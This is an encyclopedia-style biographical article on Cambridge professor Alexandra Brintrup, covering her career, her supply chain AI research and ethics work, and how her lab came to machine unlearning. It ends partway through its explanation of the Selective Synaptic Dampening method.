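# Alexandra Brintrup: career, supply chain research and work on machine unlearning

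## Education, posts and the Supply Chain AI Lab

Alexandra Brintrup is Professor in Digital Manufacturing at the University of Cambridge, where she leads the Supply Chain AI Lab at the Institute for Manufacturing, part of the Department of Engineering. Most of her work concerns how companies depend on one another for parts and materials, and how software can predict those dependencies or make decisions about them. Since 2023 she has also co-authored papers in a quite different field, machine unlearning, which deals with removing data from AI models after training.

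Brintrup came to work on machine unlearning through two doctoral students, Jack Foster and Stefan Schoepf, who joined her lab and wrote the papers with her. Their first on the subject, *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, appeared in 2024 at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. Two journal papers by all three followed in 2024 and 2025, according to the *Foster, Jack* entry in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications.

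A supply network is the group of firms that supply one another, directly or through intermediaries. A carmaker's network, for example, includes the company that sells it seats and the company that sells foam to the seat maker. A multi-agent system consists of several programs that each pursue a goal and interact, such as one for each company in a supply network. The parameters of a trained model are the numbers inside it that determine its output. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model.

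Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, says that a model after unlearning should behave like one retrained on the same data without the part to be removed. Developers may want to remove private records, copyrighted text, outdated facts or dangerous capabilities. Retraining would also remove them, but developers would have to repeat the full training each time. They can't simply find and delete the relevant parameters, because a single training example usually leaves small changes across many of them.

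### Doctoral work on genetic algorithms

Brintrup trained as a manufacturing systems engineer before she turned to AI research. Her doctorate in artificial intelligence, from Cranfield University, dealt with genetic algorithms, according to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Professor Alexandra Brintrup*. Pitch-In's *Manufacturing* dates the doctorate to 2007. She later took part in Pitch-In, a programme on the Internet of Things (networked sensors and devices).

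A genetic algorithm searches for a good design by imitating breeding. The program represents each candidate as a string of numbers, which for a chair might be the seat height, the seat depth and the angle of the back, and starts with a random population of these strings. It scores every candidate and lets the better ones reproduce more often. It makes each new candidate by mixing the numbers of two parents, occasionally changing a number at random, then scores the new generation and repeats the process. The method doesn't need a theory of what makes a good chair, but it does need a score. Scoring is difficult in ergonomics because, although a formula can check whether a seat fits the dimensions of a given body, there is no agreed formula for comfort, so a person has to judge it by sitting in the chair or at least looking at it.

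In *Ergonomic Chair Design by Fusing Qualitative and Quantitative Criteria using Interactive Genetic Algorithms* (2008), Brintrup, Ramsden and colleagues argued that designers should formally combine qualitative and quantitative criteria. If designers optimise what can be measured and only ask people what they think at the end, the search may already have discarded designs those people would have liked. The paper's framework treats every criterion, including the user's judgement, as an objective of the optimisation, and the computer and user improve the designs together over repeated rounds.

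Treating comfort as a separate objective means comparing designs that are good in different ways. One could add up weighted scores, but then someone has to decide in advance how many points of comfort a point of measured fit is worth. Multi-objective optimisation commonly avoids this with a rule called dominance. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the scores on each criterion, with higher being better, design *a* dominates design *b* when fᵢ(*a*) ≥ fᵢ(*b*) for every criterion *i* and fᵢ(*a*) > fᵢ(*b*) for at least one. Suppose chair A scores 8 for comfort and 5 for fit, chair B scores 6 and 9, and chair C scores 5 and 5. A and B both dominate C, so the search can drop C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the search keeps both and a person chooses between them.

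Brintrup and colleagues built three algorithms on their framework and tested them on the chair problem. They reported promising results for two, a parallel version and a multi-objective version, in how the scores converged, how varied the designs remained, and how satisfied the users were. One chair problem is a narrow test, and user satisfaction is close to what the algorithms were searching for, so good results on that measure are to be expected. Whatever the algorithm, interactive search is also limited because people tire of rating designs, which keeps the populations small and the rounds few.

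### Posts since the doctorate

After Cranfield, Brintrup worked at the bank ABN AMRO as a quantitative analyst, a job that usually involves building mathematical models of prices and risks. She returned to research as a postdoc at Cambridge's Distributed Information and Automation Laboratory (DIAL), where she developed multi-agent systems for manufacturing and supply chains. The appeal of these systems in a factory is that separate programs, each with limited information and its own goal, can settle the plan by interacting, without a central program that plans everything.

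She then held a research fellowship at the University of Oxford's centre for Complex Agent-Based Dynamic Networks (CABDyN). There she studied supply chains as complex networks, in which each firm is a point and each supply relationship is a link, to understand how the shape of the whole network affects its parts. Supply networks have been her main subject ever since. She was a University Lecturer at Cranfield from 2012 to 2015 and joined the Institute for Manufacturing in 2016, according to the institute. Pitch-In calls this a return, which is accurate because DIAL is one of the institute's research groups.

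As a lecturer at Cambridge, she led the manufacturing analytics research within DIAL and the manufacturing theme of the Pitch-In project. The project reviewed whether supply chains could manage themselves with the help of networked devices. It also aimed to build a tool to help manufacturers decide which goods suit automated personalisation and which still need human intelligence. The chair problem was similar, since part of the score had to come from a person.

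Brintrup became Professor of Digital Manufacturing at Cambridge on 1 October 2022, according to the university's official gazette, the Cambridge University Reporter (2022). The Org's *Alexandra Brintrup*, an entry on a website that compiles staff profiles, lists her as a professor there from 2015. That cannot be right, because she was still a lecturer at Cranfield that year and was later a lecturer at Cambridge. IFAC's *Brintrup Alexandra*, an undated membership page from the International Federation of Automatic Control, lists her as Associate Professor, presumably from the years between her Cambridge lectureship and her chair.

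That professorship was at Grade 11, the lower of Cambridge's two professorial grades. In June 2025 the General Board, which oversees the university's academic policy, recommended her for a Grade 12 professorship in the Department of Engineering from 1 October 2025. According to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the General Board on the outcomes of the Academic Career Pathways* (2025), 27 of 36 applicants were successful at that grade. The Board left the new titles to be agreed later, and in August 2026 the university's departmental pages still listed her as Professor of Digital Manufacturing.

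The dates of her posts outside the Department of Engineering are less exact. As of May 2026, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *Alexandra Brintrup*, she led Digital Manufacturing at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The role is smaller than its title suggests, since a 2025 leaflet from the Institute presented Digital Manufacturing as one of four themes in its data-centric engineering programme, which grew out of a partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The Org puts the start of the role in October 2023, which is plausible but uncertain given its mistake about the chair.

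Brintrup has two roles at the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. The Hub's *External Faculty & Junior Fellows* listed her among its outside academics in April 2026, and its *CSH Advisory Board* listed her as one of the board's nine members in May 2026. The Hub credits her as the first researcher to study large supply chains empirically as complex adaptive networks, and the first to develop algorithms that predict supply chain dependencies and disruptions. These are strong claims from an institution she advises, so they deserve a little caution.

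She is also a fellow of Darwin College, Cambridge. The university's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) lists her as a team member in *Alexandra Brintrup*. She belongs to the All-Party Parliamentary Groups on artificial intelligence and on data analytics, informal groups in which British parliamentarians of different parties discuss a subject with outsiders.

### The lab

The Supply Chain AI Lab views factories and supply chains as partly designed and partly emergent. A manufacturer chooses its own suppliers, and they choose theirs, but nobody chooses the whole network, and its behaviour can surprise everyone in it. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Supply Chain AI Lab* describes a two-step approach. Researchers first look for patterns in data that let them forecast deliveries and disruptions, uncover missing information, estimate risks, or work out the best target price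 in a procurement negotiation. Once they can predict the state of the system, autonomous algorithms are meant to take over low-level daily operations and nudge the system towards a better state. Some of the work stays inside the factory, such as using data from measuring equipment to detect a drift in product quality early enough to intervene.

The second step, software that acts for a company, is more ambitious. The lab's plans include groups of these programs that learn from shared datasets and coordinate their purchases. These plans combine modern machine learning with the multi-agent systems Brintrup worked on as a postdoctoral researcher.

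The lab sorts its research into five themes, which the Institute for Manufacturing's *People* names alongside its members:

- *Complexity and Emergence* covers how order, or trouble, arises in a supply network without anyone planning it.
- *Predicting Hidden Supply Network Dependencies* deals with links between firms that a company cannot see, such as two of its suppliers relying on the same third firm.
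- *Autonomous Supply Chains* is the work on agents that make decisions for companies.
- *Supply Chain Digital Twins* concerns computer models that mirror a real system using data from it, and how several such models interact.
- *Fundamental AI* is the theme whose name has nothing to do with supply chains.

The lab's list of current activities has an entry for each of the first four themes, and others on risk prediction and large-scale optimisation, but nothing that obviously corresponds to *Fundamental AI*, the theme where machine unlearning fits most naturally. Unlearning is general work on models, which the lab may find useful for supply chains but which does not depend on them. The lab also names three current projects, on tracing critical minerals, predicting supply chain risk and maintaining engineering products through their working life, but none is about unlearning.

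In July 2026 the lab had thirteen members: Brintrup, ten doctoral researchers, the senior research associate Liming Xu and the research associate Ge Zheng. In a small group made up mostly of doctoral researchers, one student's change of interest can shift what the whole lab publishes. Brintrup's industrial partners over the past decade include Boeing, Rolls-Royce, Jaguar Land Rover, Suzuki and Procter and Gamble. Doctoral training schemes and a charitable foundation funded the two students behind the unlearning papers, and none of those five companies appears among their sponsors.

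### Jack Foster and Stefan Schoepf

Foster studied computer science at Keele University and then robotics at the University of Birmingham. In 2020 he joined AgriFoRwArdS, a doctoral training centre for robotics in farming and food. According to AgriFoRwArdS CDT's *Jack Foster*, his doctoral project there was called "Collaborative Lifelong Learning for Robust Site-Specific Crop Management", with Brintrup as primary supervisor and the agricultural company Dyson Farming as partner.

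The project is based on the idea that a field is not uniform. A farmer who treats all of it according to its average need gives some patches too much and others too little, but no expert has time to inspect every patch. Foster proposed placing sensors around the farm and training neural networks on their readings, for instance to manage soil moisture. Each agent would keep learning from its own surroundings and from the other agents. He had tried a smaller version for a master's project, using a network that forecasts rain from wind, humidity, temperature and air pressure, so that a farm can consider both the forecast and the current soil moisture when deciding whether to water that day. In lifelong learning, also called continual learning, a network tends to lose old knowledge as it takes in new data, a well-known problem that already leads researchers in the field to think about how models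 forget.

The James Dyson Foundation and the training centre funded the work, according to *Jack Foster*, a profile from the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery (C2D3). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, funds the training centre. From October 2023, Foster was also on the Alan Turing Institute's enrichment scheme for doctoral students. By then his stated interests had moved to unlearning and privacy, continual learning, and collaboration between agents.

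Schoepf took a master's degree in management, technology and economics at ETH Zürich. He spent part of it in Brintrup's lab, where he studied reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for combinatorial optimisation problems such as routing or scheduling, which have far too many possible arrangements to check one by one. He then worked as a strategy consultant at the Boston Consulting Group in Zürich and co-founded a technology startup with backing from a European Space Agency incubator. He later returned to the lab for a doctorate.

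The Institute for Manufacturing gives his doctoral subject as cooperative AI and machine unlearning, with funding from an EPSRC doctoral training partnership. Cooperative AI is closer to the lab's usual work than unlearning is. In 2023 he, Foster and Brintrup posted a preprint on identifying, without a central authority, which firms in a multi-tier supply chain contributed to an outcome. Alongside the doctorate he has worked part-time as a student researcher at Google DeepMind. Before that he was an intern at IBM Research, where he worked on automated attacks that find weaknesses in language models.

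Cambridge's public pages did not list a finished doctorate for either man in 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Jack Foster* listed him as a research student in January, and in July the lab still listed both men as doctoral researchers, with Schoepf in his final year. Foster had by then been enrolled for about six years, which is long for a British doctorate. University staff pages are often out of date, so he may well have finished already.

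## Brintrup's case for AI in supply chains, and the risks she names

A company usually knows its direct suppliers, but only some of their suppliers and very little about the firms beyond those. Brintrup and her co-authors therefore argue that companies need software to work out the structure of their supply networks, and that software agents can then take over some of the work of watching for trouble and responding to it. They also argue that industrial AI brings its own risks, and that general ethics guidelines give manufacturers little practical help in managing them.

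### Measuring a supply network

The simplest picture of a supply chain is a line or a pyramid. A carmaker, for example, sits at the top, with its direct suppliers (tier 1) below it and their suppliers (tier 2) below them. In this picture, each firm deals only with the tiers directly above and below it.

In *The Structure of the Toyota Supply Network*, Kito, Brintrup and colleagues (2014) assembled data on the firms around Toyota and analysed them using network science. They found that the network was far from the simplified models used in much earlier research. The firms differed widely, some held key positions, and groups of them formed smaller networks that reflected product type, geography and business ties. In a related paper of the same title, Brintrup, Kito and colleagues argued that linear models fail because they leave out sideways dependencies between suppliers. Such dependencies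 matter for risk. For example, a carmaker with two seat suppliers may think it has a backup, but a fire at one foam plant could stop both if they both buy from that plant, or if one buys from it and supplies the other.

Arora and Brintrup (2021) credit Brintrup with the first map of a large supply network, in a 2011 study of more than 3,000 firms around Toyota. This credit isn't independent, since she co-wrote the 2021 paper.

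The main difficulty is the data. Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026), in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, identify MarkLines, a commercial car-industry database, as the source of the 2014 Toyota map. They built a much larger network from MarkLines data and found no recorded supply relationship for 44,244 of 76,986 firms. MarkLines covers links between carmakers and their direct suppliers better than links further down the chain, so the network looks flatter than it is and direct suppliers look more like hubs.

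Kito and colleagues used an older version of the database, which probably had the same bias. The finding about sideways dependencies holds up fairly well, because missing records hide such links rather than create them. Findings about which firms are most important are less reliable, since a firm can look central just because the database covers it well.

### Inferring the missing links

Wichmann, Brintrup and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting supply chain maps from news articles using deep neural networks*, explain why asking suppliers who supplies them often fails to fill the gaps. A supplier that names its sources gives the customer a chance to bargain harder or to buy from those sources directly. The customer can demand disclosure in the contract, but it can't easily check whether the list is complete.

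Wichmann and colleagues tried to recover the links from news instead. Their program took one sentence and one pair of companies at a time and chose between five answers:

- the first company supplies the second
- the second company supplies the first
- the two have a looser or uncertain relationship, such as a partnership
- one owns all or part of the other
- the sentence shows none of these relationships.

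Seven people labelled 8,231 pairs of companies in 3,887 sentences, mostly about cars and aerospace, to train and test the program. Supply deals are rare in ordinary news, so the researchers picked about half the sentences by hand. They also replaced the company names with placeholders, so that the program had to learn from the wording instead of memorising that Denso supplies Toyota. The labellers agreed closely, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

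The researchers scored the program using F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of its finds that are correct and recall *R* is the share it found of everything it should have found. Their best model, a neural network that reads each sentence in both directions, scored 0.72 over all pairs.

That number overstates how well the program finds supply links. Nearly 70% of the labels were "none" or rejects that the researchers merged with that category, so a program that always answered "none" would score almost as well. On supply links, the score was 0.51 when the sentence named the supplier first and only 0.25 when it named the customer first. Even with the supplier first, precision was 0.42, so more than half the links the program reported were wrong. I expect more false alarms in ordinary news, where supply deals are rarer than in the test sentences.

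Wichmann and colleagues presented these scores as a first baseline and expected newer language models to help. Britain's statistics office later tried such models on sentences provided by Brintrup's lab, according to the ONS Data Science Campus' *Using Natural Language Processing for the analysis of global supply chains*. In *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, Fukada and Mizuno (2026) had a language model read the short summaries that search engines return for Chinese companies. For publicly traded companies, they found 9.3 times as many relationships as appear in a standard database built from company disclosures. This figure measures coverage, though. The database mainly covers each firm's largest partners, so it can't be used to check how many of the extra links are real.

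Reading every sentence correctly would still not produce a reliable map. In an example from Wichmann and colleagues, one article reports that Velocity Composites supplies GKN Aerospace, and another that GKN has a contract with Airbus. Velocity's parts may not end up in Airbus aircraft, because GKN has other customers.

Another method predicts missing links without needing any text about them. *Predicting Hidden Links in Supply Networks* introduced the Supply Network Link Predictor, which starts from the part of the network that a manufacturer already knows. It computes features of that part, such as how many links a supplier has, and trains a classifier to estimate which other links probably exist. The lab later turned to graph neural networks, which can learn useful patterns from the network without relying on a few hand-picked features. In *Supply Chain Link Prediction on an Uncertain Knowledge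 Graph*, Brockmann, Kosasih and colleagues (2022) extracted links from web text and then predicted more, while tracking how uncertain each link was.

Companies want these predictions because many supply links are hidden, which also makes the predictions hard to check. *A machine learning approach for predicting hidden links in supply chain* criticises supplier surveys as difficult to verify, but so are predicted links. Researchers usually test link prediction by hiding some known links and seeing whether the program recovers them. Good results show that it can recover the kind of link that gets into databases, but the links that companies keep secret may follow different patterns. False alarms are also hard to count, because a predicted link that is missing from the data may still be real. A manufacturer can reasonably ask a supplier about a predicted link, but shouldn't drop a supplier because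 of one.

### Agents that respond to disruptions

With even a partial map, a company can try to work out which news matters to it. AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup (2026), in *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach*, built a system of seven agents for this, each running on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI. They describe it as the first system to go from a news report to a recommended action with minimal supervision. It works as follows:

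1. A monitoring agent reads a news article, classifies the disruption, and lists the affected countries, industries and companies.
2. A query agent searches a stored map of the company's supply network, down to tier 4, for chains of suppliers that include any of these.
3. A product agent searches the web for what each firm in those chains sells to the next.
4. A visualisation agent draws the affected part of the network.
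5. A risk agent scores the direct suppliers and picks out the ten most at risk.
6. A decision agent, playing the role of chief supply chain officer, writes a plan, which a person approves, changes or rejects.
7. A sourcing agent looks for replacement suppliers and checks the map to see whether the same disruption affects them.

The risk score for a direct supplier is a weighted sum:

risk = 0.35 × breadth + 0.25 × dependency + 0.20 × criticality + 0.10 × centrality + 0.10 × depth

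Breadth is the number of disrupted firms beneath the supplier, weighted toward closer tiers, and depth is the furthest tier the disruption reaches. Criticality reflects how important the disrupted firms are in the network, and centrality reflects the supplier's own importance. Dependency is a ratio, presumably the share of the supplier's own sources that are disrupted. Ordinary code does the calculation, so the language model can't get the arithmetic wrong. The plan should recommend replacing a supplier that scores 0.6 or more, watching one between 0.45 and 0.6 more closely, and leaving the rest alone.

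AlMahri and colleagues illustrate the system with Mercedes-Benz and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The map showed no direct suppliers in either country, but the query agent found that Johnson Matthey, a direct supplier based in Britain, depended on the Russian mining company Norilsk Nickel. The product agent connected this to palladium, used in catalytic converters, and the sourcing agent suggested the Belgian company Umicore as an alternative. The example illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence that the system works, because the researchers chose the article by hand, well after the event. The risk scores in the example also came from a different formula, with 70% of the weight on centrality and 30% on tier.

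The main test used 30 invented disruptions, ten each for Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and BMW. In seven of them nothing on the map was affected, so the right response was to do nothing. Experts wrote the scenarios and worked out the correct answers by hand. The researchers then scored four of the seven agents:

| Agent | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.991 |
| Query | 0.980 |
| Risk | 0.962 |
| Decision | 0.899 |

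In their abstract, AlMahri and colleagues give a range of scores from 0.962 to 0.991, which leaves out the decision agent. Its lower score is odd, because the scored part of its job was to apply two fixed thresholds, which a few lines of ordinary code could do without error. Human graders also gave its explanations of how each disruption affected the network only 0.317 out of 1 for accuracy. This weakens one of the system's main safeguards, because a manager who has to approve the plan may well rely on those explanations.

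A full analysis took 3.83 minutes on average and cost about eight cents. AlMahri and colleagues compare this with a survey in which companies typically took five days to respond to a disruption, which would make the system almost 1,900 times faster. This comparison overstates the speedup because the system only produces a plan, and someone still has to review it, negotiate with a new supplier and move the orders.

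A bigger problem is that the experts used the same map and risk formula as the agents, so the test measures how faithfully the agents follow a procedure, not whether that procedure picks out the suppliers that would really fail. The map also looks very incomplete. It contains 34 direct suppliers for Tesla, 33 for Mercedes-Benz and 19 for BMW, although AlMahri and colleagues say a typical carmaker has hundreds. Newer language models would probably read the news more accurately than GPT-4o, but they would still miss any firm that isn't on the map. The gaps could also penalise openness, because a supplier whose own suppliers are well documented has more firms that can count against it than one that keeps them secret.

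Errors also pass from one agent to the next. When the monitoring agent misread an article, the query agent could find no affected suppliers, so the later agents had nothing to score or decide. A manager could wrongly conclude from this that no suppliers were affected.

All seven agents work for the same company, which makes the problem easier than coordination between companies, where agents would have different employers and interests. Brintrup was the corresponding author of *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (2024), on language-model agents that try to reach consensus across a supply chain. Errors could travel further in such a system. If a shop's agent mistakenly orders too much, the wholesaler's agent may read the order as a rise in demand and order even more from the factory. Simulations in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), a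 study from outside the lab, showed local errors compounding in this way. However, further training on synthetic supply chain data made the agents much more reliable, and they still ran the chain at lower cost than human decision makers. I think this decently supports Brintrup's view that agents can do some of this work, as long as companies test how often they fail badly as well as their average performance.

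### Risks in everyday industrial AI

AlMahri and colleagues worry mostly about agents making mistakes. Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, consider a wider set of risks, including harm from systems that work as their owners intend. They argue that manufacturers struggle to apply general principles such as fairness and transparency. They also see a skills problem, because AI in a manufacturing company typically comes either from engineers who learn it on the job or from an AI team that knows little about manufacturing.

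They respond by following an AI system through its life cycle, from preparing the data to creating, verifying, deploying and maintaining the model. At each stage they describe cases, name the risk in each, and ask what researchers should find out. They give 22 illustrative cases and 38 research questions, some on issues that affect every stage, such as cost and outsourcing. This method usefully ties an abstract worry like unfairness to a particular step where someone could address it.

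In one of the simplest cases, a company uses warehouse records to predict when orders will arrive, and the system flags items due on Friday as three days late. The items arrive on time, but fewer people work in the warehouse on Fridays, so staff often don't log them until Monday. If nobody had noticed, the company would have marked down reliable suppliers because of its own staffing. The lab's later unlearning work also deals with data entry errors in delivery records.

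In another case, a company makes equipment that lasts 20 to 25 years but has only five years of records in its main database. Older records are scattered across spreadsheets, and some are inaccessible because the people who filed them have retired. A system that uses the database to rate suppliers will favour newer ones. Every record in the database may be correct, so checking for errors wouldn't reveal the problem.

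Workers face similar risks. One company in the paper wants to evaluate workers' performance and removes gender from the data to avoid bias. The data still includes each person's shift, and women there tend to prefer day shifts because of caring responsibilities, so the model can still infer gender from shifts.

The surveillance cases are more troubling, because better data wouldn't fix them. In one, a factory installs cameras during the Covid-19 pandemic to check that workers keep their distance and wear protective equipment. The system is meant to hold no personal information, but the company then combines it with personal data, such as how many complaints a worker has raised, to estimate who is likely to join a union. The company warns workers with high scores to stay away from certain colleagues, or moves them to other shifts. Brintrup and colleagues also discuss a report by the Open Markets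 Institute, an American advocacy group, on Amazon's warehouses. According to whistleblowers, handheld scanners alerted a manager when a worker had been idle for more than 18 minutes in a shift, and idle time included going to the toilet or getting water.

Suppliers can also be targets of surveillance, including through the kind of tool Brintrup's own lab develops. In one case, a company uses software to predict hidden links in its supply network, which connects one of its suppliers to an anonymous firm. From the firm's location and products, the company works out that the supplier also sells to its main competitor. Because the prediction is correct, it harms the supplier by exposing a relationship the supplier had a legitimate reason to keep secret. A more accurate tool would make this problem worse.

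Brintrup and colleagues raise the argument that companies have always watched their workers and suppliers, and that AI only adds scale and accuracy. They ask whether people in manufacturing, including those under surveillance, agree. I don't find the argument very convincing, because scale changes what an employer can do. Software can time every toilet break or combine everyone's complaints, shifts and movements into a score, which a supervisor can't do. Brintrup and colleagues also say that workers have little power to refuse such systems or question how they work.

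In the paper, Brintrup and her co-authors mostly call for research. They ask how workers without AI skills could check a model for bias, whether workers should be able to refuse some uses of their data, and whether policymakers should stop companies from reusing data for a new purpose. They also ask whether manufacturing needs its own code of conduct and whether AI standards for the sector should be enforceable. Their suggestions for companies are more definite and include ethics review boards, public reports on responsible AI, whistleblowing roles and rewards for good practice. They are cautious about regulation, warning that strict enforcement could hold back innovation and that a hands-off approach could allow the harms they describe.

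The cases show how things can go wrong, but not how often. The authors say they drew them from current practice, but most have no named company or source, and a reader can't tell whether what happened in the union case is rare or common. The 38 questions aren't ranked by priority, so a small manufacturer that found the general frameworks hard to use might not know where to begin with these either. The cases are more useful than the questions, because someone who has read about the Friday deliveries will probably check how dates get into the database before blaming a supplier.

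The paper mentions the 2023 calls for a six-month pause on major AI releases as a sign of growing concern, without supporting or opposing them. It takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI. The most dangerous cases it describes are a food label that leaves out an allergen and a cleaning robot that takes an unsafe shortcut and starts a warehouse fire.

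## How machine unlearning entered the lab: Selective Synaptic Dampening

In August 2023, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup posted their paper on Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a method for making a trained model forget chosen data without retraining it. Neither student seems to have joined the lab to work on unlearning. Their earlier projects were about farms, logistics and cooperation between companies. The closest to unlearning was Foster's work on how to stop models from forgetting.

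### From continual learning to unlearning

Schoepf's master's project in early 2021 was about packing a container when several shippers share a vehicle, according to SCAIL's *Updates*, the lab's news page. Foster arrived that autumn to apply graph-based machine learning to food production. In July 2022 the lab announced a project on how digital twins from different organisations could make decisions together, with funding from the Alan Turing Institute and the consulting company Accenture. An early University of Cambridge profile of Schoepf describes a similar doctorate with the same two supporters and doesn't mention unlearning. He planned to use digital twins and multi-agent reinforcement learning to find processes in different companies that depend on each other, and to negotiate changes that would make the companies more resilient.

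Foster was already working on continual learning by then. According to AgriFoRwArdS CDT, he gave a talk on it to Dyson Farming in May 2022. The talk had almost the same title as a paper he and Brintrup posted in September 2023.

The loss of old knowledge in continual learning, called catastrophic forgetting, happens when training on a new task B overwrites parameters that an old task A needed. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation, which holds back changes to the parameters that matter most to the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimises

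error on B + (c/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

where θᵢ is the current value of parameter *i*, θᵢᴬ is its value after task A, Fᵢ is its importance to task A, and *c* sets how strongly to protect the old task. Moving an important parameter adds a large penalty, so training looks for a solution to B that mostly changes the others. Such a solution often exists, because a large network can do the same job with many different combinations of parameters.

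The importance scores come from the diagonal of the Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average over the data of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *y* for an input *x*. The derivative, or gradient, measures how fast the logarithm of that probability changes with the parameter. Suppose the gradients for four images are 3, −3, 1 and −1. They average to zero, because a change that raises the probability for one image lowers it for another, but their squares average to 5, so the parameter matters. If the score is close to zero, a small change to the parameter will hardly affect any answer. The full Fisher information also has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is impractical for a network with millions of parameters, so the method keeps only the diagonal, with one score per parameter. *A continually expandable foundation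 model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the same definition a decade later.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. When they protected every parameter equally, the network kept most of its skill at the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. When they used the Fisher scores to decide how strongly to protect each parameter, it could do both tasks.

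In *Towards Robust Continual Learning with Bayesian Adaptive Moment Regularization*, Foster and Brintrup (2023) used a harder test. The network trains on digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, and must then tell all ten apart without being given the pair each digit came from. Elastic weight consolidation scored about 20%, the same as no protection at all and roughly what a network would score if it could classify only the last pair.

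Their own method, BAdam, estimates how uncertain each parameter is and changes it less when the uncertainty is low. An earlier method did this too, but learned slowly. Foster and Brintrup suspected that this slow learning left its parameters uncertain and easy to overwrite for too long, so they added the faster updates of Adam, a standard training algorithm. BAdam scored 41% on the digits and 31% on a similar test with pictures of clothing, where most of the other methods scored about 21%. This is an improvement, but the network still got most of the answers wrong. They did not compare BAdam with methods that store old examples and replay them, which generally do better on such tests.

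Foster and Brintrup concluded that the importance scores in existing methods didn't seem to be what limited their performance. SSD also relies on scores of this kind, but uses them to choose which parameters to shrink, while elastic weight consolidation uses them to choose which to protect. It is reasonable to infer that Foster's work on continual learning led to SSD, but the paper and the students' profiles don't explain how the project began or who had the idea.

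Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) had already pointed out, in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, that their method for forgetting data was related to elastic weight consolidation. Their method used the Fisher information of the data to be kept to decide how much noise to add to each parameter. The SSD paper compares its method with this one, so the link could also have come from reading earlier work on unlearning.

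Data privacy may also have led the lab to machine unlearning. Two months before posting SSD, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup submitted *Identifying contributors to supply chain outcomes in a multi-echelon setting* (2023), which presents a method for finding which company in a supply chain is responsible for a change in quality or delivery time when none will share its data. Each company trains neural networks on its own data to predict the outcome, and reports only how uncertain the predictions are. The less uncertain they are, the more that company probably influenced the outcome. The researchers tested the method on data from a production line in Detroit, treating each step as a separate company, and got results comparable to those of a standard method that needs all the data in one place.

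Schoepf and colleagues also warn that a model trained on several companies' data can leak information through its parameters. A company worried about this might well want its data removed from the model. However, they revised the paper in May 2024, so the warning may have come after SSD. The two papers list the same four funding sources, including a partnership between Accenture and the Turing Institute.

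Later descriptions of the lab's work include a role for unlearning in supply chains. According to C2D3's *Mr Stefan Schoepf*, Schoepf's work on cooperative AI includes removing outdated information, for example when a supplier leaves the system. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Fundamental AI* lists unlearning next to continual learning among the techniques the lab develops for supply chain problems. Both pages are undated, so the lab may have found this use for the method afterwards.

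The lab's students had already published general machine learning research, so unlearning was not a complete departure. One of them, Tim Pearce, completed a doctorate in 2020 on neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty, according to SCAIL.

Foster presented SSD as a poster at AAAI in Vancouver in February 2024. In AgriFoRwArdS CDT's *Jack travels to Canada for AAAI-24* (2024), he recalled meeting people from industry who were unexpectedly working on similar topics. He may explain how he came to the subject in his thesis. His studentship ended in January 2025, and AgriFoRwArdS CDT's *AgriFoRwArdS Alumni* describes him as still working to submit the thesis.

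### How SSD chooses and shrinks parameters

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, which the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. Retraining from scratch uses only the retain set. In *Fast Machine Unlearning without Retraining through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup argued that developers can remove the forget set's influence from a model without retraining it, and that the model can still perform well on the retain set.

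The best unlearning methods in 2023 typically avoided training a new model but still needed some further training on the retain set to protect or repair the model's performance. This took computing time and required the developer to keep the training data available. Methods that needed no further training existed, but they were very slow and performed worse.

SSD works as follows:

1. Compute the importance of every parameter to the full training data, using the diagonal Fisher information. The developer does this once and stores the scores.
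2. When someone asks for data to be forgotten, compute the importance of every parameter to the forget set.
3. Select the parameters whose forget-set importance is more than α times their full-data importance.
4. Shrink each selected parameter towards zero, and leave the rest alone.

For a selected parameter, the rule is

new value = old value × min(1, λ × full-data importance / forget-set importance)

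The developer chooses α and λ. With a higher α, SSD selects fewer parameters, and with a lower λ, it shrinks the selected parameters more.

SSD compares each parameter's importance to the forget set with its importance to the training data as a whole, because a parameter can matter to both. Suppose the model has to forget pictures of rockets. A parameter that helps it detect edges matters a lot for rockets, but also for bicycles and bridges, so shrinking it would damage the whole model. It is safer to shrink a parameter that matters far more for rockets than for the full training data.

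With α = 10 and λ = 1, SSD selects a parameter whose importance is 50 to the forget set and 2 to the full data, because 50 is more than 10 × 2. It multiplies the parameter by 2/50 = 0.04, so a value of 0.8 falls to 0.032. If the importances were 15 and 2, SSD would leave the parameter unchanged, because 15 is less than 20.

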